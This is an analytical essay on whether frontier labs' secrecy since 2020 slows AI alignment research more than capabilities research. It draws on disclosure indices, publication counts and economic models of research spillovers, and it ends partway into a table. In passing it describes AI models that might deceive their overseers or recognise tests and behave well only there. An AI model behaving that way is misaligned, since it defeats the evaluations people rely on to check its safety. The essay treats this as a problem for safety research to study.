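# Does secrecy slow AI capabilities research as much as alignment research?

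## The claim that secrecy hurts alignment research more, and the objection from capabilities

A handful of companies known as frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. Through the 2010s, company researchers mostly published their methods. The leading labs now keep much of their work secret. Researchers who worry about the risks of advanced AI disagree about the effects of this secrecy, but a common view among them is that it slows work on making AI safe more than it slows work on making AI powerful.

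Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computation. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) classifies work on more efficient language models and better reinforcement learning (training by reward) as capabilities research. It divides alignment research into developing new training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, and studying whether those methods work.

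Some research is hard to classify as either alignment or capabilities work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers developed RLHF as an alignment method, but it also turned text predictors into products that people pay for. Anthropic counts it as safety research and acknowledges that others dispute this.

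The secrecy asymmetry is the claim that withholding research slows alignment work more than capabilities work. The claim can be true even if secrecy also slows capabilities work.

### Why alignment might need openness more

The argument starts with the claim that a lab can improve capabilities without help from outside researchers. A capabilities researcher who changes a training method can see within days whether the model predicts text better or scores higher on a benchmark. Customers also provide feedback by paying for models that do more. And a lab that runs short of ideas can still make progress by using more computation, because larger training runs improve models fairly predictably.

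An alignment researcher with a theory about when a model would deceive its overseers has no score that quickly shows whether the theory is right. A model may behave well in a test because it is aligned or because it has recognised the test. When experiments don't quickly expose a mistake, other researchers have to find it, and secrecy keeps them from seeing the work.

Daniel Kokotajlo makes the strongest numerical claims, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo predicts that if a company trains AGI in secret, only a few dozen people will be responsible for working out whether it is aligned, and an equally small group of executives and officials will decide which of their warnings to believe. Kokotajlo estimates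 that giving outside scientists access to the models and the safety arguments would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. This estimate is based on the number of people, and nobody has measured how many more flaws the extra people would find.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes how present rules limited its work on a report about whether companies could lose control of their models. METR had to show in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish bore on that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that humans can't read, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, which is the kind of question that turns up problems nobody had thought of. For months only a small group inside METR could discuss the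 answers, and when a wider circle of peers saw the material, they raised many new considerations. This is one evaluator's account, and an evaluator has an interest in more access, but it gives specific examples of how secrecy hinders outside checking.

In most of machine learning, the more important a result is, the more firmly researchers expect to be able to reproduce it. Frontier safety seems to reverse this norm. Governments increasingly rely on companies' safety claims, but outsiders often can't repeat the experiments behind them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper, calls this "evidential inversion".

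*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* offers a decent reply to this argument. It raises the possibility that many of the same weaknesses in today's AI systems hold back both fields, since these systems judge evidence poorly, handle messy conceptual questions badly and become unreliable when there is no right answer to check against. Capabilities researchers face such questions too. They must use judgement to decide which idea deserves an enormous training run, and the feedback is slow and expensive. The two fields therefore differ only in degree in how easily they can measure progress, and even if secrecy hurts alignment research more, how much more is an open question.

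### Two policies that depend on it

The obvious policy is to publish alignment work and keep capabilities work private. The philosopher Nick Bostrom laid the groundwork in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), arguing that openness about safety measures is plausibly good for both present and future generations, while openness about source code and science might intensify competition around the time advanced AI arrives. Similarly, OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter that it expected to do less traditional publishing and put more weight on sharing safety, policy and standards research. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish capabilities work, to avoid speeding up capabilities progress. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* extends the idea to governments.

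Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, argued in 2024 against publishing either alignment or capabilities research. Leake argues that building some superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, is easier than building one that does what people want, and that many more people with far more money are attempting the easier task. Nearly every insight into how AI works helps both groups, including insights from alignment research, because a system that is easier to understand or steer is more useful to its owner. A published insight therefore mostly helps the larger group. Leake says researchers should ask before publishing whether a result helps alignment more than capabilities, and thinks that it almost never does. Leake grants that silence would slow alignment researchers down, but argues that alignment has more steps that must happen one after another, so it gains more from extra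 time than from extra researchers.

According to one reply to Leake, more than ten people work directly on improving AI for every one who works on safety. If all the safety researchers switched to capabilities and were just as good at it, they would add less than 10% to that effort. If they stopped publishing and their own field slowed by half, this would set back safety much more than it could set back capabilities. The 50% is an illustration, and the argument no longer holds if safety researchers produce ideas that are unusually valuable for capabilities. Leake's defenders cite RLHF as an example.

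Other critics said that capabilities researchers have plenty of ideas, most of them wrong, and that the scarce thing is knowing which ones work at scale, which takes expensive experiments to find out. If they are right, a stray insight from an alignment blog is nearly harmless, but a frontier lab's paper showing that a method worked in a large model is one of the most valuable things a rival could read.

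In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Hobbhahn and Chan recommend that researchers first show work with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people and publish the rest widely. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained network's internals, what computation it performs. Hobbhahn and Chan could trace very few capability gains to the interpretation of particular networks. But they warn that better tools would probably help alignment and capabilities in proportion, so the small number of gains may only reflect how weak the tools still were. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes a case in which interpretability did influence capabilities research. The designers of Hyena, a language-model architecture, credited published interpretability work among their inspirations. The case study's author doubted that such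 designs would become the state of the art, and took the episode as a small confirmation of a real worry.

Anthropic's policy of withholding capabilities work and Leake's policy of withholding everything both rest on the assumption that published ideas speed up capabilities research. If that is true, withholding those ideas slows it down, and people who want secrecy for capabilities work have conceded much of the case against the claim that secrecy hurts alignment research more.

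### The objection

Laid out in steps, the objection is this:

1. Capabilities research advanced through open work: published papers, shared code and ideas from universities.
2. The leading labs then withdrew from publishing.
3. A field that advanced by sharing loses speed when the sharing stops, so the withdrawal should have slowed capabilities research, including at the labs that withdrew.
4. That loss is about as large as the loss that alignment research suffers from the same secrecy.

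If all four hold, there is no secrecy asymmetry worth the name. Someone can accept the history and the slowdown, however, and still reject the claim of equal size. A little arithmetic shows why that claim carries so much weight. Suppose that under full openness alignment research would need *A* years to learn how to make very capable systems safe, and capabilities research would need *C* years to build them. Secrecy reduces the speed of alignment research to a fraction *a* of what it was, and the speed of capabilities research to a fraction *c*. The two now take *A/a* and *C/c* years, so alignment arrives in time only if

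*A/C* < *a/c*.

Equal losses leave the order of arrival unchanged. The asymmetry is the claim that *a* is smaller than *c*, and a modest difference can matter. With *A* = 9 and *C* = 10, alignment gets there a year early. Let secrecy cut alignment to 80% of its speed and capabilities to 90%, and alignment needs 11.25 years against 11.1: slightly too late, although secrecy slowed both. Evidence that secrecy slowed capabilities research therefore doesn't refute the asymmetry by itself. (The sum is crude, since it treats the fields as independent. Anthropic maintains that many safety methods can only work on large models, in which case slower capabilities research also delays some alignment research.)

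### Who pays, and when

Whether the labs' withdrawal slowed capabilities research depends on several separate questions, and an answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to another.

A lab that withholds a finding loses the corrections and extensions that outsiders would have supplied. Its rivals have to rediscover the finding or do without it, and the field as a whole repeats work. One of these harms can grow without the others growing. In the simple model in *Strategies for differential divulgation of key ideas in AI*, building AGI takes some number *k* of key ideas. If each team keeps the ideas it finds, the team that finds them fastest gets a head start, so secrecy hurts the rivals and helps the leader. We may therefore learn very little about the field from a frontier lab that keeps up its pace after it stops sharing its findings.

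In alignment research, the harm from secrecy extends beyond the labs. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) lists duplicated safety work across labs, outside teams who must guess what the labs already know, and models released without a safety technique that a competitor had found and kept secret. A lab that misses a rival's method for catching deception also puts the people who use its models at risk, whereas the loss from missing a method for cheaper training is mostly commercial.

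It is uncertain whether secrecy slows or speeds up capabilities research overall, because publication changes labs' incentives as well as their knowledge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model of labs in a race. If the labs publish all capability findings immediately, they share one frontier, so no lab can pull ahead through its own research, and each takes into account all the danger its research adds. With three labs, the research share falls to 0.06%, compared with 0.33% when only the contest between them is removed. This result is a benchmark for total openness, since any research a lab keeps private restores the motive to hurry. Still, it shows how secrecy could both waste ideas and speed up the race.

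When labs stop publishing, everyone, including those labs, can still use the earlier papers, so secrecy cuts off only new ideas. Its effect should appear gradually, as researchers use up the old ideas that are still useful. So if capabilities keep improving at the same rate for two or three years after labs stop publishing, that is only weak evidence that openness never mattered. The delay also gives one reason to think secrecy hurts alignment research more. Alignment is a younger and smaller field with fewer published ideas to draw on, so losing access to new ones should hurt it sooner.

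Finally, a lab that stops publishing can still read everyone else's papers. It loses access to their work only if they stop publishing too, and even then ideas leak. A former OpenAI employee quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research* said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If secrets spread most easily to well-funded competitors, through job changes, gossip and spies, and least easily to academics and independent evaluators, then secrecy deprives outside alignment researchers of ideas while barely hindering rival labs. This seems the best single argument that secrecy hurts alignment research more, but it depends on an empirical claim about who learns the secrets.

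### What evidence would settle it

The claim that capabilities research advanced through open work gains support if the main components of current models trace back to public papers, especially if labs adopted methods that their competitors or universities had published. It loses support if most of the improvement came from larger training runs or unpublished engineering. Tracing a method to a public paper is not quite enough to establish the claim, since a lab might soon have found the same method unaided.

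The withdrawal of methods from publication is easier to check. Fewer papers from frontier labs, and technical reports that leave out architecture, data and training methods, would confirm it. Evidence that substantial methods still appear in print, or that other developers publish enough to replace what the frontier labs hold back, would count against it.

It is harder to tell whether the withdrawal of papers slowed capabilities research, because nobody can observe the same years with those papers published. It would be good evidence of a slowdown if the rate of improvement for a given amount of computation fell some time after labs began withholding papers, or if several labs had separately worked to discover the same thing. Steady or faster progress counts against a large effect, but money, staff and AI assistance have all grown in the same years and could hide a real loss. If secrecy slows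 the labs that practise it, closed labs should lose ground to open ones with similar resources.

Testing whether secrecy slows both fields equally requires evidence from both. The objection that it does would be stronger if outside alignment researchers, using models anyone can download, kept finding what the labs find internally, or if labs kept sharing alignment results after they stopped sharing other research. It would be weaker if outsiders could not rerun the experiments behind labs' safety claims, or if alignment findings on older public models did not hold for the secret ones. In either case, the evidence would count against the objection only if capabilities researchers shut out of the same labs were not falling behind just as fast.

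## How far AI labs have stopped publishing since 2020

A lab that announces a new language model can publish some things about it and withhold others. The weights, which are the trained parameters, let anyone who downloads them run the model. The training code and data help a well-funded outsider rebuild it. The recipe consists of the architecture, the number of parameters, the amount of computation, and the hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose before training, such as how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of text. Rival researchers probably learn most from the recipe. The leading labs began to withhold weights in 2019 and 2020 but mostly kept publishing recipes until 2023, so the withdrawal that matters most to capabilities research came later than 2020.

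### Weights first, then recipes

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in February 2019, it released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the full weights that November. In 2020, OpenAI didn't release GPT-3's weights and instead sold access to the model through an online service. But the GPT-3 paper gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), its architecture, the mix of its training data and its hyperparameters.

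Google released the weights of T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, in 2019 and those of the Switch Transformer in 2021. It did not release the weights of LaMDA or the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, but it described both models in papers in 2022. Google, DeepMind (then a separate lab under the same parent company) and OpenAI all withheld weights partly because they feared misuse.

Nine language models similar to GPT-3, built by various developers between 2020 and 2022, illustrate what was normally published before developers became more secretive. The developers almost always published the algorithmic details and hyperparameters, but they released no training code for five of the models and the full training data for only one, GPT-NeoX-20B from the volunteer collective EleutherAI. EleutherAI couldn't afford to search for good hyperparameters at a scale of 20 billion parameters, so it based its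 own on those in the GPT-3 paper. According to one rough estimate from 2022, a full set of published hyperparameters reduced the computation needed to replicate such a model by 8%, with anything from 1% to 20% plausible. A lab that already ran its own large experiments would probably have benefited less.

OpenAI broke with this practice in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer (the standard neural-network design for language models) that OpenAI trained to predict text, using public and licensed data, and then adjusted with RLHF. That description would fit many large models of the time. Most of the report covers GPT-4's capabilities, limitations and safety. OpenAI left out the model's size and the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the training method and how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. It also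 said it planned to share technical details with more outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

OpenAI cited competition as a reason for secrecy. Hiding a method gives a company an edge only if rivals would have used it, so OpenAI evidently believed that publishing would speed them up. This is some evidence that capabilities researchers benefit from each other's papers, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI lost anything by publishing less.

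Other companies also became more secretive. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, attributed the change to ChatGPT, whose release by OpenAI in November 2022 set off a race to sell AI products. By early 2024, Albergotti reported, top AI firms were asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. Google had shared little about the inner workings of Gemini, its most advanced family of models. Anthropic held back capabilities findings while promising to publish its safety research, and Meta was still releasing models and papers. Albergotti doesn't name the firms that asked staff to stop publishing, so it's hard to know how many did.

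Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told Albergotti that big technology companies were still publishing a lot of AI papers, but that those papers were less likely to explain how the most advanced models worked. If Zhang is right, counting papers could miss most of what the companies have stopped disclosing.

### Scoring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers launched in October 2023, measures disclosure more directly. It scores a company and its flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics such as where the training data came from, how much computation the company used and which uses it forbids. In 2023, ten developers scored 37 on average. The average was 58 for 14 developers in 2024 (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*) and about 41 for 13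 companies in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

Much of the rise in the Foundation Model Transparency Index's average score in 2024, and of its fall in 2025, comes from changes in the method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed, on average, information on 16.6 indicators that it had never made public. Without those disclosures the 2024 average would have been about 41, not far above the 2023 figure. For 2025 the researchers kept only 9 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and adapted the rest, often making them stricter. The changes in the average therefore don't show whether companies as a whole grew more secretive.

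Some of the details are better evidence. The number of companies willing to submit a report fell from 14 to 7, and the researchers had to gather the evidence on six others themselves. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI's score rose by one point in 2024, when the researchers were still scoring it on GPT-4, and fell by 14 in 2025. Harder questions could explain its lower score but should affect its rank less, and it dropped from second to fifth among the six companies scored in all three years.

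The 2025 results by topic are the most useful for judging secrecy. The table gives Wan and colleagues' scores for five of the companies on six topics. Each score is the percentage of a topic's indicators that the company satisfied.

| Topic | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | DeepSeek (R1) | IBM (Granite 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it acquired data | 8 | 25 | 33 | 17 | 100 |
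| What the data contains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Compute | 0 | 0 | 11 | 44 | 100 |
| Basic facts about the model | 0 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| Risks | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Mitigations | 80 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

OpenAI and Google scored zero for basic facts about the model, such as its size, its architecture and any other models it derives from. Two years after the GPT-4 report, leaving out these details had become ordinary practice for both. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that releases its weights, did much better on the model and on compute, but badly on nearly everything else. IBM shows that a company can disclose almost everything, but it had far less frontier know-how to protect. It put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million. Wan and colleagues observe that the developers are most opaque about the models that probably took the most computation to train.

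OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed far more about risks and mitigations than about how they built their models, which is roughly what we would expect from a policy of publishing alignment work and hiding capabilities work. Google's scores follow the same pattern more weakly. The scores for risks and mitigations somewhat overstate the companies' openness, because most of the indicators measure whether a company disclosed something and only a few measure whether an outsider could check it. Only IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk evaluations, and no company released the equivalent for its mitigations.

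### Counting papers

John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science is done, pointed out in 2015 that Theranos, a blood-testing company later exposed as a fraud, had almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. He wanted to know whether AI companies followed the same pattern, so he and his colleagues counted the companies' papers. They posted the results in July 2026 as a bioRxiv preprint, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*. The design and results below come from 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news report on the preprint.

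The study covered all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, that existed at some time between 1998 and 2025. The researchers found 2,077 journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as a lead author, of which 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had none. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received almost 40%. Even at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, only eight people had published five or more qualifying papers. Together, the companies accounted for about one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025.

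These numbers show how little the companies publish, but not whether any of them stopped. Many of the 317 presumably sell products built on other firms' models and never had a research programme to close. OpenAI's large share of the citations probably comes in large part from papers published before 2023, since papers collect citations for years. The sample also covers only private companies, so it leaves out Google and Meta, two of the biggest publishers in the industry.

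The researchers didn't count blog posts or technical reports either, though companies now announce many of their results that way. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told 许 that the choice between a journal and a blog matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the result and build on it. Counting technical reports wouldn't have measured that, because OpenAI would have received credit for the GPT-4 report even though it leaves out the details of how the model was built.

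### Why the wider literature became more open

Over the same years, published AI research became much easier to check. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 on seven yes-or-no items, including open code, open datasets and a description of the hardware. Among papers that reported experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The rise began before 2019, when NeurIPS became the first of the five conferences to introduce a reproducibility checklist, so the checklists can't have started it.

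The researchers estimate that the share of reproducible papers grew from 28% to 64%. This estimate is much less certain than the figures on sharing because it relies on an earlier study that reproduced 6 of 7 papers with open code and data, and 5 of 15 with open data only. The test for open data is also fairly easy to pass, since a paper needs to use only one public dataset, and papers that test a method on a standard benchmark normally do.

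The conference figures are consistent with the Transparency Index because different people wrote the papers and built the flagship models. Universities can share more code every year while the companies that train the most capable systems disclose less. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, examined about 9,250 papers with published code from four areas of AI and found that purely academic teams still wrote most of them. Company researchers mostly wrote with academics. According to research that Houssard cites, companies built all ten of the largest models of 2023.

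The conference data also contains only submitted papers. A lab that decides not to write up its best result doesn't lower the percentage of papers that share code and data, because the missing paper appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Suppose that in 2024 the conferences published 11,000 experimental papers and 64% of them shared both. If frontier labs had held back another 300 papers that would all have shared both, publishing them would have raised the figure only to 65%, even if they included the most valuable findings of the year.

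OpenAI and Google have stopped explaining how they build their best models, but they still release papers and safety evaluations, and the rest of the field has become more open. The objection that secrecy should have slowed capabilities research too therefore rests mainly on the loss of methods for building frontier models and of knowledge about which ideas work at large scale. Everyone, including the closed labs, can still read most of the ordinary literature.

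### Choosing a date for a before-and-after test

The clearest single date for the decline in publishing is March 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 report left out information that the company had published for GPT-3. But the gap in the public record starts somewhat earlier, because the research behind GPT-4 was finished before the report came out. Google's change is harder to date, but it had happened by February 2024. DeepMind's reported embargo on strategically important papers came later.

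Any effect on rivals would also be delayed, because they could still use methods published in 2022 or earlier. The fairest comparison is therefore between 2020–2022 and 2024 onwards, with 2023 as a transition year.

ChatGPT's success gave companies a reason to guard their methods and persuaded investors to put far more money into AI, so spending on computation jumped in the same years that disclosure fell. Any test of whether secrecy slowed capabilities research therefore has to estimate how much progress came from the extra computation.

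## What economic models predict when research firms stop sharing

When one firm's research helps other firms that didn't pay for it, economists call the benefit a spillover. Spillovers speed up research because each firm can build on the others' findings. They also weaken the incentive to do research, because a firm earns less from a discovery its rivals can copy. AI labs that stop sharing lose the extra speed but have more incentive to do research. The objection that secrecy should have slowed capabilities research holds only if the lost speed outweighs the stronger incentive.

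### Five labs that share

Suppose that several labs each do an amount of research *R*, and that each can read and use a share *s* of what its rivals do. If *s* is 1, the labs publish everything at once. If *s* is 0, nothing gets out. A lab's usable research, *U*, is its own plus whatever it can use of its rivals':

*U* = *R* + *s* × (the rivals' total research)

More usable research makes progress faster, but with diminishing returns, since researchers try the most promising ideas first and get in each other's way. A power below one captures this:

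speed = *k* × *U*^λ, with λ between 0 and 1

The constant *k* only sets the units. With λ = 0.5, a lab needs four times as much usable research to go twice as fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses the same value for labs' research compute.

If five labs each do one unit of research and share all of it, each has 5 units to draw on. If all five become secretive and *s* falls to 0.3, each lab has 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 units. Its speed falls to the square root of 2.2/5, or about 66% of what it was, so losing more than half of its usable research slows a lab down by about a third.

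Nobody has measured *s*, and 0.3 is only an illustration, but *s* probably doesn't fall to zero. In three of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers doubted that labs could keep an advantage to themselves, because ideas leak and rivals make the same discoveries independently.

Growth in research could easily hide the loss. If every lab did 2.3 times as much research, each would have 5 usable units and would progress at the old speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how far AI can speed up AI research, collects estimates that frontier labs' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025 and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates the labs would make up the loss in eight to fourteen months. Anyone who looked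 only at the speed of progress would think secrecy had not slowed the labs, although they would have been progressing 50% faster if they had kept sharing.

This version of the model assumes that ideas never get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which each advance can make the next harder, so that steady progress needs ever more research. They estimate very roughly that labs' research effort and the efficiency of their algorithms have both been tripling every year. With those figures in the five-lab example and λ still at 0.5, secrecy slows progress by a third at first but only by roughly 15% after two years. A lab that has found less has used up fewer of the easy ideas, so it gradually regains its old speed, but it stays about nine months behind where it would have been without secrecy.

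If that is right, someone measuring the rate of progress several years after the labs stopped sharing could find almost no slowdown, even though secrecy had set the labs back by most of a year.

### One lab withdraws, then the rest

The example so far assumes that all five labs stop sharing at once. If only one stops, it can still read all of the other four labs' research, so it keeps its 5 usable units and loses no speed. The other four can use only 0.3 of that lab's research, which leaves them with 4.3 units each and makes them 7% slower. The table continues the example until all five have stopped sharing, with speeds relative to full sharing.

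| Labs that have withdrawn | Speed of each secretive lab | Speed of each lab still publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 93% |
| 2 | 93% | 85% |
| 3 | 85% | 76% |
| 4 | 76% | 66% |
| 5 | 66% | – |

Withdrawing never slows the lab that does it. If two labs are already secretive, a third runs at 85% whether or not it withdraws, but withdrawing slows everyone else. Any lab that cares even slightly about its lead will therefore withdraw, and all five end up a third slower than if they had kept sharing. This is a standard free-rider problem. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025), which models language models as partly public goods, similarly finds that firms choosing how closed to be end up less open than would be best for society. In that model, though, stronger spillovers make every firm more open, so firms don't all become completely secretive.

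The free-rider result is awkward for the objection, which holds that the labs that withdrew slowed themselves. In this model a lab pays for other labs' secrecy and never for its own. When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design in March 2023, many other developers were still publishing, so the model gives OpenAI almost no reason to have slowed down then. The slowdown should have come later and grown as Google and others withdrew. (A secretive lab must still do enough research to understand what it reads, an ability that economists call absorptive capacity.)

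The example slightly overstates the advantage of being the only lab to stop publishing, because it treats the rivals' output as fixed. If the four publishing labs progress 7% more slowly, they presumably have about 7% less to publish, and the secretive lab then progresses about 3% more slowly. Its slowdown is still smaller than each rival's.

Labs also differ in size, and secrecy would slow the small ones more. Suppose one lab does 5 units of research and four others do 1 each. If each shares only 30% of its work, the big lab slows by 17% and each small one by 39%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with little compute catch up with the frontier, assumes that every developer benefits from better algorithms, with the caveat that progress could slow substantially for everyone behind the frontier if frontier companies kept their advances to themselves. *Universal Dynamics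 of Punctuated Progress* (2026), a study of how people break records, found that holders of the current best solution kept setting new records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell steeply.

### When ideas depend on each other

Secrecy can do far more damage when findings aren't interchangeable, which is often the case, but the five-lab model adds them together as if they were. Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness includes a model in which a team must have every one of several key ideas to build advanced AI, though Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic.

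Suppose each of five labs has a 39% chance of finding any given idea within some period. If they pool their findings, they have a 92% chance. If AI needs only one idea, pooling a little more than doubles a lab's odds. If it needs five, a lab working in complete secrecy has about a 1% chance of finding them all, while the pool has a 65% chance. The chance that at least one of the five secretive labs succeeds is still only about 5%, and they would need about two and a half times as long to reach 65%. This is probably the strongest theoretical support for the objection, since recent AI systems do combine many separate methods. The support weakens quickly if ideas leak, because a lab missing one idea needs only one leak.

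Bostrom's model leaves out money. A firm might accept slower progress if secrecy let it keep more of the profit. *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2009) identifies conditions under which a firm earns more when rivals copy it. With a single invention, a competitor only takes profit from the inventor, and patents help. But when each invention builds on the last, the sequence ends if nobody finds the next one, and two firms that try different approaches are more likely to find it than one.

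Suppose a firm working alone has a 50% chance of finding each next invention. It can expect to find one more before the sequence ends (a half, plus a quarter, plus an eighth and so on). Two firms that try independently have a 75% chance each time and can expect three. If copying leaves the original firm with half the profits, it earns the profits of one and a half inventions instead of one. So when inventions are valuable enough to make research costs a minor matter, the firm gains from its rival's copying. If it keeps less than a third of the profits, it loses. More generally, write *p₁* for the chance of success with one firm and *p₂* for the chance with two. With an even split of the profits, Bessen and Maskin's condition is

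*p₂* > 2*p₁* / (1 + *p₁*)

Copying must also take time or money, because rivals who could copy instantly and for free would drive the inventor's revenue to zero. Frontier AI seems to meet this condition, since a rival that knows exactly how a lab trained its model still needs the chips to train its own.

Bessen and Maskin's theory is about patents, and they explicitly set aside inventions that firms can protect by secrecy. A patent publishes an invention and bars rivals from using it, whereas secrecy hides the invention but lets rivals use it if they rediscover it. Secrecy is also often incomplete. The source code of the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet stayed secret, but its success showed competitors that customers wanted built-in graphics, and they added the feature to their own spreadsheets cheaply. Competitors can learn the same kind of thing from a chatbot on public sale. If rivals only need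 to know that something is possible, withholding the method delays them less than a patent would.

### When sharing weakens the reason to invest

An older, opposing argument comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who held in the 1940s that firms innovate partly because they expect a period of monopoly profit. Bostrom applies this to AI by considering a general rule that pushed all developers to be open. Developers would repeat less of each other's work but might also spend less on research, and Bostrom concludes that the rule could speed up or slow down progress overall.

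Bostrom reaches a different answer for a single lab that opens up by itself, which would plausibly speed up progress because its rivals would still have their own reasons to invest. He assumes, however, that the money the lab gives up by being open would not otherwise have gone into research. That assumption is false for a frontier lab that puts its revenue back into training runs.

In the five-lab example, secrecy avoids slowing progress only if it causes each lab to do at least 2.3 times as much research as it would have done under full sharing. The same rise from another cause could hide the slowdown but wouldn't remove it. So secrecy still slows the labs if investors would have put the money in anyway, but it may not if they invested because secrecy protected their returns. ChatGPT set off both the spending and much of the secrecy, so we can't tell from total spending which happened.

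*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, models three labs going through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to put into capabilities research. A lab that reaches the end of this period sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys everyone's stake. Moving slowly makes catastrophe less likely because safety research has more time to accumulate.

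A lab will accept one more month of delay only if that month removes enough danger. Gan calculates the threshold, as a percentage of cumulative danger per month, as

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ is how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. The first term is three times *r* because a lab that speeds up gets all the benefit of its own early arrival but adds only a third as much danger as if all three labs sped up. The second term comes from the incentive to win the prize.

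In this model, secrecy makes capabilities research much faster. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all three labs advance together, so the second term disappears and the first shrinks to *r*. The threshold drops from 8.3% to 0.25%. The share of compute spent on research falls from 50% to 0.06%, the takeoff period lengthens from 18 months to 69, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

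It is doubtful how far this applies to the labs' withdrawal since 2023. The labs in Gan's model slow down because they fear catastrophe, and the 75% is an input that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. At 25%, labs that share everything still put only 0.72% of their compute into research. But if extra months taught them nothing about safety, they would not slow down at all, because Gan's model gives research no other downside and leaves out revenue from customers. Labs that didn't expect their next model to be dangerous would have had no such reason to slow down.

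Partial openness also has a weaker effect than full openness. A lab that publishes six months late gets a six-month head start, which by Gan's figures multiplies its odds of beating a rival by about 1.6. Gan leaves out foreign labs, which could read the published findings and keep racing.

The model also leaves out the spillover. When Gan's labs share a frontier, it advances at the speed of one lab doing the average amount of research, so pooling three labs' ideas adds nothing. Including a benefit from pooling would not reverse the result. With an exponent of 0.5, pooling could make three labs at most 1.7 times as fast, while cutting research from 50% to 0.06% of compute makes progress about 29 times slower at any given level of capability and compute. Gan's result therefore depends on how strongly labs respond to the prize and the danger, and those responses come from assumed numbers that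 nobody has observed.

### Whether safety research loses more

None of these models shows whether secrecy slows alignment research more than capabilities research. Bostrom considered the question and began with the argument that if a lab keeps its AI system secret, outsiders can't work on making it safer or more effective, so at first glance "it may look like a tie".

Bostrom then gives reasons why safety might gain more from outsiders. One is that developers have more trouble noticing their own mistakes about safety. Another is that safety benefits everyone, so outsiders may be more willing than the developer to work on it.

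In the same paper, however, Bostrom argues that safety work is likely to be fairly open in any case, so it would gain less than capabilities work from extra openness in general. By the same reasoning, a general move to secrecy would slow capabilities research more, provided that labs keep publishing their safety work. But safety researchers also need access to the models themselves, which papers don't provide.

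### When the cost is large, small or negative

The answer in the five-lab example depends heavily on the assumptions. In each row below, *s* falls from 1 to 0.3 and λ is 0.5 unless noted otherwise.

| Assumption changed | Effect of secrecy on speed |
|---|---|
| None | 34% slower |
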